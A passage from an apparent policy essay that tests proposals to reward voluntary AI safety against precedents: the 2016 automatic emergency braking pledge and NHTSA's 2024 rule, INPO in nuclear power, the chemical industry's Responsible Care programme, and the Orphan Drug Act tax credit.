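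NHTSA estimated that about 65% of new vehicles met the braking tests in its rating programme, according to the preamble to its later braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Two older technologies, electronic stability control and equipment for seeing behind the car, had reached only about 70% while they were part of the programme. NHTSA concluded that only regulation could reach every vehicle.

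Companies that value a rating will also lobby to make it easier to earn. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking to the programme and toughen its existing braking tests for the 2026 model year. The carmakers' trade group objected that its members needed more time and that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings. In September 2025 NHTSA (2025) postponed the changes by a model year. Any reward that a government controls, including Arbel's, is vulnerable to the same lobbying.

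### How quickly the companies complied

In the first year of reporting, less than a third of new vehicles had a system that met the pledge. The share rose to about half the next year, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. NHTSA put it at about 90% for vehicles built in 2022. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all twenty companies had passed 95% by August 2023.

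The table shows the percentage of each company's light vehicles that had the system, for production years ending in August. Some later figures repeat earlier ones because companies could stop reporting once they reached the target.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
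| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
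| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
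| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

Not every jump in the table reflects a change in the cars. Jaguar Land Rover reported zero until 2020, but Consumer Reports found automatic braking standard on 62% of its 2019 models. The company had not reported that those systems met the pledge's requirements. Honda fell back below 95% in 2022 because of supply problems and faced no penalty.

The 95% threshold also let companies neglect their heavier trucks. By 2023, General Motors had met the target for all its vehicles combined, two years early, although only 6% of its trucks above 8,500 pounds had the system. Ford had equipped 78% of its heavier trucks and Stellantis 47%, while Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs.

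It is hard to say how much of the overall rise the pledge caused, because almost the whole industry signed, leaving no group of ordinary carmakers for comparison. Mercedes-Benz was already at 96% in the first report and plainly needed little encouragement. Mashaw and Harfst argue that many of NHTSA's recent rules required equipment carmakers were already adding, which market pressure and fear of lawsuits might have made nearly universal anyway. The same could be true of the pledge.

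The slowest companies provide the best evidence that the pledge mattered. Fiat Chrysler fitted automatic emergency braking to 14% or less of its vehicles for four years, and then, as Stellantis, went from 43% to 96% in the last year before the deadline period began. General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover all rose by more than 20 percentage points in that year. A sudden change in customer demand probably doesn't explain the timing.

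The threat of regulation probably doesn't explain the jump at Stellantis. Congress didn't order NHTSA to write a braking rule until November 2021, and carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. The pledge seems to have made a real difference at the companies that were behind, and much less of one at the leaders.

### The effect on crashes

IIHS research found that warning and automatic braking together cut rear-end crashes by half, and a warning alone cut them by more than a quarter. The 2016 fact sheet gave a lower figure, 40%, for systems that met the pledge. The progress reports do not describe how the researchers compared cars with and without the system. The method matters because early buyers often chose the system as an option, and careful drivers may have been more likely to choose it. The same selection effect makes Volvo's seat-belt figures hard to interpret.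 A good study would compare the same models with and without the system and allow for differences between their drivers.

Even if automatic emergency braking halved rear-end crashes, it may not have halved deaths. Police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and 1,798 people died in them, fewer than one for every thousand crashes. A system that prevents many low-speed collisions could greatly reduce crashes but have much less effect on deaths.

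IIHS first forecast that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and by 2020 it had raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. The higher number of crashes equals about 2% of the rear-end crashes in 2019. It is small partly because new cars replace old ones slowly, and partly because the original forecast covered only the three years that NHTSA expected the pledge to save compared with issuing a rule.

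### Three years sooner than a rule

NHTSA arrived at those three years by assuming that 2025 was the earliest it could realistically bring a rule into effect. It had good reason to expect delay. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* cites a congressional report which found that by 2022 NHTSA had issued six of the 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all late. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) gives the example of an electric vehicle safety standard that NHTSA began in 1991 and issued in 2010.

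The braking rule took longer than NHTSA had predicted. The agency completed it in April 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029, six years after they had met the pledge for light vehicles. That gap overstates the pledge's advantage, because the 2029 rule is much stricter and NHTSA could probably have finished a rule sooner if it had required cars only to slow by 10 mph.

### A weak standard and a late mandate

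Consumer Reports supported the pledge but thought its terms were too weak. When NHTSA published the first progress report, Friedman called for every system to work at highway speeds and detect pedestrians. In 2020 he wanted NHTSA to ensure that all new cars had such systems by 2025, and in 2021 he asked it to set standards covering cyclists too, by day and night.

NHTSA later conceded much of this, writing in the 2024 rule that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge did not cover. The pledge also left out pedestrians, which was at least as serious an omission. Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019, about three and a half times as many people as died in rear-end crashes.

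The market may also do less to spread pedestrian detection, because it protects people other than the buyer. NHTSA made this point, and doubted that carmakers would adopt pedestrian detection as quickly as they had adopted automatic braking for other vehicles. The ratings did help. By 2023, according to Consumer Reports, a new car typically came with pedestrian detection. However, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, where IIHS had found that most systems performed poorly.

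The pledge may also have delayed a mandate. NHTSA said in 2016 that it would continue its regulatory work on braking, but it did not propose a rule until 2023, after Congress had ordered one. In 2020 NHTSA's deputy administrator, James Owens, was still defending the voluntary approach, saying it was producing "significantly faster deployment" than regulation would have. By then, Mashaw and Harfst had described NHTSA as an agency that coordinated self-regulation and avoided fights over mandatory rules because courts and politicians had made those rules so hard to defend. If they are right, NHTSA might have put off a braking rule even without the pledge.

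Supporters of the pledge make a strong argument that it put the equipment in cars years before any law could. Somebody who bought a General Motors car in 2023 was better off with a basic system then than with the promise of an excellent one in 2029. NHTSA was right to accept the pledge in 2016, but it could have started work on a stricter rule the same year, and it was a mistake to wait seven years before proposing one.

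### The federal rule and its delays

The rule that NHTSA announced in April 2024 goes far beyond the pledge.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect and avoid them in tests, in daylight and darkness |
| Automatic braking at higher speeds | No requirement | Up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |
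| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's production | All new light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Deadline | Production year from September 2022, or 2025 with heavier trucks | September 2029 for most companies |
| If a company fails | Bad publicity | It cannot legally sell the vehicle |

In NHTSA's 2023 proposal, the 62 mph figure applied to tests in which the driver also braked, and the limit was 50 mph if the driver did nothing. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

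Mashaw and Harfst had observed that carmakers rarely fight rules requiring what they already do. Nearly all new cars had some form of automatic braking by 2024, but this rule demanded much better systems, and the industry fought it. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency made limited changes in November 2024. The head of their trade group called the result "a disastrous decision". In January 2025 the group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month at the new Trump administration's request, and it was still on hold in March 2026.

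On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the extension as done, but the public has 60 days to comment before the agency can make it final. NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. In 2024 the agency called the technology mature and reported that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures.

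NHTSA also fears that carmakers could not certify some vehicles in time to sell them, according to the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years to prepare. The group, an alliance of insurers and safety organisations, also opposes any weakening of the requirements. Weakening is possible because NHTSA is asking for comments on whether the requirements are practicable and on the danger of cars braking for no reason.

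Until NHTSA makes the change final, the legal deadline remains September 2029. Before that date, federal law does not stop a carmaker from selling a new car whose automatic braking meets only the 2016 standard, or one with no automatic braking.

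## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Running a nuclear plant or a chemical works safely depends on thousands of decisions about maintenance, training and waste, most of which outsiders never see. That makes safety harder to check than the carmakers' braking pledge, which required one piece of equipment, so anyone could count the cars that had it. American companies in both industries set up programmes to improve these decisions after major accidents. The nuclear programme has an excellent reputation, but it is hard to measure how much it contributed to the industry's improvement. Members of the chemical programme did no better than companies that stayed out of it, and may have done worse.

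### How the nuclear institute works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The utilities had good reason to police each other, because an accident at one plant had damaged all their reputations. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, called them "hostages of each other". Trout thinks AI companies are in much the same position (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025).

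INPO inspects every plant about once every two years. Around 2011 there were 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. An inspection takes five to six weeks. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, quotes a description of inspectors spending two weeks analysing plant data, two weeks at the site and another week reviewing their findings. A team usually has about 20 members, some of them full-time inspectors and others from rival utilities, who know from their own work what a well-run plant looks like.

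INPO then grades the plant. It sends its assessment to the company and, according to the Oil & Gas Journal, presents the grades of all plants at a conference of the utilities' chief executives. The reports are otherwise confidential, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face the heads of the other utilities but not the press. The confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it also means the public has to take the system largely on trust.

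A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. A utility could legally leave INPO, but it would lose access to this insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that a mutual is better than an ordinary insurer at making companies watch each other. He points out that the operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before Three Mile Island. One accident is weak evidence for his argument, since nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without that insurer.

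The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is backed by the threat of action from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Trout cites an episode from Rees's history in which INPO passed damaging information to the NRC and so brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer. Every utility knows that INPO can go to the NRC, though it has seldom needed to.

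The institute had less influence at first. According to industry slides on the website of CSIS, a Washington research centre, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the dispute and responded by giving INPO more authority. The slides do not explain why.

### Plant performance since 1979

American nuclear plants run much better than they did in 1979, and the country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since. The best evidence of INPO's contribution comes from 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The researchers modelled INPO's effect on American reactors and concluded that the institute had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

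A model of this kind depends on its assumptions about what would have happened without INPO, and no group of American utilities stayed out of INPO to provide a comparison. The NRC also became stricter after the accident. Utilities had commercial reasons to improve too, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive. In an interview with the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gave the utilities' own staff "the bulk of the credit" and named INPO as one of several bodies that had helped, along with the insurer NEIL and the industry's research institute.

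The absence of accidents is even harder to interpret, because serious nuclear accidents are rare. Suppose each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The country would have a better than 60% chance of going 47 years without one. If INPO had made the reactors ten times safer, the chance would be about 95%. Nobody could tell from the accident record alone which was true. Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure because they happen often enough to count, but a plant that rarely shuts down might still cope badly in an emergency.

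People who know both systems think highly of the institute. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and that it makes today's level of safety possible. His opinion deserves attention because regulators don't usually rate a private body above their own agency. But he was also defending a plan to reduce the NRC's inspections, which he justified partly by citing the industry's own strong safety culture.

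### Whether safety culture came before regulation

Arbel credits INPO with instilling professional safety norms "even before regulators codified them". This is true of some practices. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated to INPO some of its authority over operations and maintenance training, so a private programme became part of public regulation there.

Self-regulation is a misleading description of the nuclear power industry as a whole. The NRC has licensed and inspected reactors since 1975, and another federal agency did so before that. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls the Three Mile Island accident the industry's first significant wake-up call and lists attitudes towards "safety and regulation" among the fundamental problems of the time. Regulation therefore came first, then the accident, and only then a serious effort to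 change the culture. That effort went well beyond what the law required, but it depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

The newest nuclear companies have developed outside this culture. Nine of them are taking part in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, and Camacho found that only one of the nine had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Several of the rest said they might join later, and many have not built anything yet. Still, the fear of another Three Mile Island does not appear to be enough to bring in companies that did not live through the accident. Insurers may eventually do more to persuade them, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

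### High reliability organisations

The high reliability organisations that Arbel takes as his model run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. He quotes the political scientist G. I. Rochlin, who says these organisations all control "both hazard and probability", meaning that they limit both how much harm an accident could do and how likely one is.

Research on organisations with good safety records can describe how their staff behave, such as how they report mistakes or respond to small warnings, but it is much less useful for showing a company how to achieve such a record. Researchers who study only these organisations can't tell whether others have the same habits and still have accidents. Even if the habits do cause the good record, a company might copy the meetings and checklists without acquiring the attitudes behind them.

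The US Navy's submarine programme comes closest to showing that an organisation can create such a culture on purpose. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes, according to the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. After the nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy took 54 days to establish a system called SUBSAFE. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since.

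SUBSAFE encourages what naval officers call "chronic uneasiness", but doesn't rely on it. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office checks that everyone follows the rules. Inspectors certify designs, materials and construction, and the submarine must keep its certification throughout its life. The Navy could impose all this because it commanded its own staff and paid its contractors. SUBSAFE is good evidence that people can build a safety culture, but the Navy built this one with mandatory rules and audits.

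The oil industry shows how much a company's behaviour can depend on where it operates. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, even though many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation, without separating the two. It seems unlikely, though, that a company's staff would care about safety in the North Sea but not in the Gulf of Mexico. European regulators required companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety, while American regulators did not require this until after the 2010 spill.

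### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation, already poor, became worse. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company could do little to restore its reputation alone.

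Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the program as an attempt to change corporate culture, and report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions by 2000. Every member of the American association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, emergency planning and customers' safe use of products.

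The codes set out what companies should organise but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

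King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. Since 1987 the federal government had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They calculated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size and product type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

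The companies that joined were dirtier for their size and type of product than those that did not, and after 1990 their relative performance improved more slowly. The yearly shortfall was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' annual improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. But that second test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members; the evidence that they improved more slowly is weaker.

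The industry's total pollution fell by nearly half during the period. The decline sped up after 1990 because of non-members. After allowing for size and other differences, the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while the average member sped up by less than two points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it had a benefit that comparing members with non-members would not show.

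Selection effects might make the programme look worse than it was, whereas in the seat-belt and braking figures they could make a safety measure look better. For example, members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared dirtier at the start. King and Lenox acknowledge this possibility, and their models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

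Later research tried to account more directly for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and reached a harsher conclusion. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated the effect of membership using factors that predict whether a company would join, such as whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that earlier association membership affected pollution only through the programme. This is debatable, because companies that join a lobbying group may differ from others in ways that also affect how much they pollute.

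Joining an environmental programme could make a company pollute more because, as King and Lenox plausibly suggest, membership worked as a kind of insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member could show that it followed accepted industry practice, and campaigners had more reason to pursue companies that had not joined. This is the weak point in Arbel's argument about reasonable care, especially when companies follow a code only on paper.

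The industry disputed the criticism. Its representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Andrew King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. The emissions research shows that the programme failed without outside certification, so requiring outside checks was a sensible response. But the research covers only the years before the reform and doesn't establish that certification fixed the programme.

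Outsiders were already rewarding membership while the programme was at its weakest. King and Lenox mention that managers of socially responsible investment funds favoured companies that adopted trade association standards. If the government had offered these companies a tax credit or priority in its purchasing, as Arbel proposes for AI, it would have rewarded a group that was dirtier than average and improving no faster than other companies.

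### Why the two programmes differed

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals, before the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All 26 utilities with reactors | About 160 of 1,500 companies |
| Checks | A visiting team about every two years | Companies assessed themselves |
| Penalties | Low grades, higher premiums, a possible report to the NRC | Gentle pressure from other members |
| Role of the organisation | Safety and reliability only | Lobbying as well as safety |
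| Main private benefit | Fewer costly shutdowns | Better public image |

Shared reputation alone can't explain the difference, since in both industries companies suffered for each other's accidents. It can also give companies a reason to hide problems. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and other plant owners pressed the two to settle as damaging details about both came out. Chemical companies had even more reason to work on their image. King and Lenox argue that the industry's programme began as a response to bad publicity rather than to pollution, and a trade association can improve publicity without reducing pollution.

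The threat of regulation was not enough to make individual chemical companies carry out Responsible Care either, though it may well have persuaded the industry to start the programme. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, repeats the view that the programme began as an attempt to "head off an avalanche of regulation". A company could benefit from the programme's political protection while leaving the expensive work to others, which economists call free riding. In nuclear power the threat was more specific, because INPO could point the NRC to a particular plant.

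In 1975 Congress changed the law so that all nuclear operators would have to contribute if one of them caused damage beyond its own insurance. Trout notes that despite this shared financial risk, they created no effective body to police each other until after the Three Mile Island accident. They would have paid only after a disaster, which perhaps seemed remote, whereas their later mutual insurer charged premiums in advance.

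Group size probably mattered too, because 26 chief executives can tell which of them is falling behind more easily than 160 can. Nuclear utilities also had less reason to keep useful methods from one another, because regulation limited competition between them. And they kept much of the benefit of running their plants well, while the benefit of cleaner air near a chemical works went mostly to its neighbours.

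The most convincing explanation is the combination of inspection and penalties. Chief executives can't put pressure on poor performers without knowing who they are, and INPO's grades identified them. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can judge companies and penalise them. But there are only two programmes to compare, and they differed in almost every respect, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

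The oil spill offers some support for keeping safety work separate from lobbying. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because it focuses only on nuclear safety. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote the oil industry's technical standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The federal government then adopted many of these standards as regulations. Arbel hopes that voluntary practices will become the basis for later law, as they did here, but these practices were too weak.

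### Lessons for AI companies

Researchers have mostly looked to the successful industries for guidance on AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that industry groups were key to making both safer, and that similar groups could apply AI companies' expertise and resources to new risks without overburdening the companies. They make two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded.

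By the oil spill commission's figures, major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights grew at least tenfold, so the accident rate per flight fell by more than 95%. But aviation, like nuclear power, had a strong federal regulator throughout, and choosing two successes makes voluntary programmes look more reliable than they are. An AI industry group without inspections or a regulator behind it would be more like the early Responsible Care.

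Other proposals borrow more from nuclear regulation than from INPO. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several, including one by Wasil under which a developer would have to show that its work keeps certain risks below a fixed threshold. Ortega suggests that AI companies decide in advance which events they will report as incidents. Ortega's idea would be much easier to adopt voluntarily, because a company can list reportable events now, whereas proving that a risk is below a threshold requires a reliable way to measure it.

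Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum "has a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He doubts that competing AI companies will police each other without help, partly because they distrust one another and partly because competition law limits what they can agree to. He proposes requiring them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that would inspect its members as NEIL and INPO do. This would give the companies a financial reason to watch each other before an accident happens. But Congress would first have to pass the kind of mandate that Arbel considers out of reach.

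## Tax credits: orphan drugs and AI safety research

Arbel bases his proposed tax credit for AI safety research on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards American drug companies for working on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed, as he writes, but companies would have developed some of them anyway. A better test of a credit is how much spending happens only because of it. The Act did cause some additional spending, but it also paid for a good deal of research that needed no subsidy. Some companies also seem to have defined subtypes of common diseases as separate rare diseases to qualify.

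### The Orphan Drug Act

By 1982 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies can sell in the United States, had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases (Wesley Yin, 2006, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*). Companies sometimes owned a drug that might have helped but did not bring it to market, because they could not patent it or because testing it would have cost more than they could earn from so few patients.

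The Act's main reward was a tax credit worth half of what a company spent on clinical trials. The company could still deduct the other half from its taxable income as a business cost. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a review of the research, puts the combined tax saving at about 70% of trial spending.

Companies also got seven years of exclusive sales, during which the FDA would not let a competitor sell the same drug for the same disease. At first this protection covered only unpatented drugs, but Congress extended it to all orphan drugs in 1985. *Special FDA designations for drug development* lists smaller benefits, including research grants, closer help from the FDA, and exemption from an application fee that can exceed $3 million.

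Congress originally defined a rare disease as one for which a company could not reasonably expect to recover its costs from American sales. This limited the subsidy to drugs that needed it, but proving that a drug would lose money was difficult and expensive, and few companies responded to the incentive. In 1984 Congress added a much simpler test, under which a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, so most companies no longer had to show that they needed the money. Companies can still use the old test for a more common disease, according to *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response to combat neglected tropical diseases*.

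The credit became expensive. An article by RAPS, a professional body for people in drug regulation, included a forecast that its cost would rise from about $2.3 billion in 2017 to more than $15 billion in 2027. In 2017 the House voted to abolish the credit and the Senate voted to reduce it to 27.5% (BioCentury, *Not so bad*). The two chambers settled on 25%, half the original rate (Brennan, 2017, *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half*).

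The same law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made deductions less valuable too. Before the change, a company that spent $100 million on an orphan drug trial saved $50 million through the credit and $17.5 million through the deduction. Afterwards it saved $25 million and $15.75 million. A company that spent the same amount testing a drug for a common disease saved $35 million through the deduction before the change and $21 million afterwards. The tax advantage of choosing the rare disease therefore fell from $32.5 million to $19.75 million, or by about 40%, ignoring any other research credits.

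### How much research the Act added

Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were uncommon but affected more than 200,000 people. He used two trade publications to count the new drug trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994. Since the more common diseases did not qualify for the credit, they give a rough idea of what would have happened to the rare ones without the Act.

Companies began about 11 trials a year for the rare diseases before the 1984 change and about 72 a year after it. Trials for the other group also rose, from about 19 a year to 70, which means that much of the growth had nothing to do with the Act. After allowing for this, Yin estimated that the Act increased new trials for rare diseases by 68%.

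If he is right, about 43 of the 72 trials a year would have happened anyway and 29 were additional. Companies may have been able to claim the credit for all 72, so around 60% of the eligible trials did not need a subsidy. The share of the money that went to those trials could be different, because some trials cost much more than others.

The drug industry's estimate is similar. A 2015 report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in collaboration with the trade group BIO, said that companies would probably not have developed 67 orphan drugs, or 33%, without the credit. Industry groups used this figure to defend the credit, according to RAPS, but it also implies that companies would have developed the other two-thirds anyway.

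The effect was strongest at first. Yin found that new trials for rare diseases rose by 182% in the first three years, compared with the other group, and by less than half as much after that. He thinks companies began by testing the drugs they had shelved. For the rarest diseases, the effect largely faded once companies had done this. It lasted longer for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, although the study included only nine of these.

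In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) concludes that tax credits seem to achieve less where a drug's potential revenue is small, because a credit lowers the cost of developing the drug but does not increase the revenue from selling it.

It is harder to say how much of the increase the tax credit caused. The Act's other reward, seven years of exclusive sales, started at about the same time, so comparing trials before and after the Act cannot separate the two effects. Yin left exclusivity out of his analysis, reasoning that a patent usually protects a drug better. But Crowley, of the drug company Amicus, told BioCentury (2024) that exclusivity was the most powerful incentive in the Act.

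Yin's second test has the same problem. Six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, grew past the 200,000-patient limit during the study period, and new trials for them fell by about 30% compared with similar diseases. But companies working on those six lost eligibility for both exclusivity and the credit.

The 2017 cut is a better test in principle, because Congress halved the credit and left exclusivity unchanged. In the master's thesis *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, Yang (2022) compared trials for rare and common cancers before and after the cut. The number of orphan drugs in development fell slightly relative to the others, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. Yang had only two years of data after the cut, and companies plan trials well in advance, so an effect might have shown up later.

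Developers and policy scholars had told BioCentury in 2017 that they expected the cut to have little effect because stronger incentives remained. Crowley later said that it "has to have had an impact". He may be right, but nobody seems to have measured the impact convincingly. The Act as a whole clearly increased research on rare diseases, and the credit probably contributed, though less than Arbel suggests.

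### Narrowing a disease to qualify

Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify as rare, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have it in its late stages. The FDA gave a drug called Spheramine orphan status for those patients alone. If the drug had reached the market, doctors could have prescribed it to anyone with Parkinson's, though its maker, Titan Pharmaceuticals, could have advertised it only for the late stages. Yin uses the case to illustrate what he calls "balkanization", in which a company artificially divides up a common disease to get the tax credit, but he does not show that this was Titan's motive.

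Some narrow definitions make medical sense, since a drug may work only for patients with a particular gene. Yin therefore looked for signs that companies were responding to the 200,000-patient limit. A company with a drug for a very common disease loses a lot if it can advertise to only a small group of patients, so the temptation to define a disease narrowly should be greatest just above the limit. After the Act, trials for narrow versions of diseases rose far more where the full disease had between 200,000 and 500,000 patients than where it had more than 500,000.

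The six diseases that outgrew the limit fit this pattern. Trials for the full diseases fell, while trials for narrow versions of them almost quadrupled. Doctors also prescribed orphan drugs approved for a narrow version of a common disease more than three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for a similar number of patients.

Yin concluded that about 25% of the extra trials were balkanization. At least 10% were trials that companies would have run anyway under another label, and the rest of the balkanized trials were new trials of drugs whose markets were too large to justify the subsidy. These figures are approximate. Part of the estimate depends on just six diseases, and one of his other comparisons found no statistically significant rise in narrow definitions. Still, balkanization occurred even though the rule set a clear numerical limit and a specialist FDA office applied it.

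One remedy is to make companies repay the credit on any drug that earns enough to suggest it never needed one, as 1% Steps for Health Care Reform's *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposes. Six of the ten drugs with the highest revenue in the United States had received an orphan designation. Yin similarly suggested requiring repayment once sales to patients outside the approved group pass a certain level.

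### The credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose

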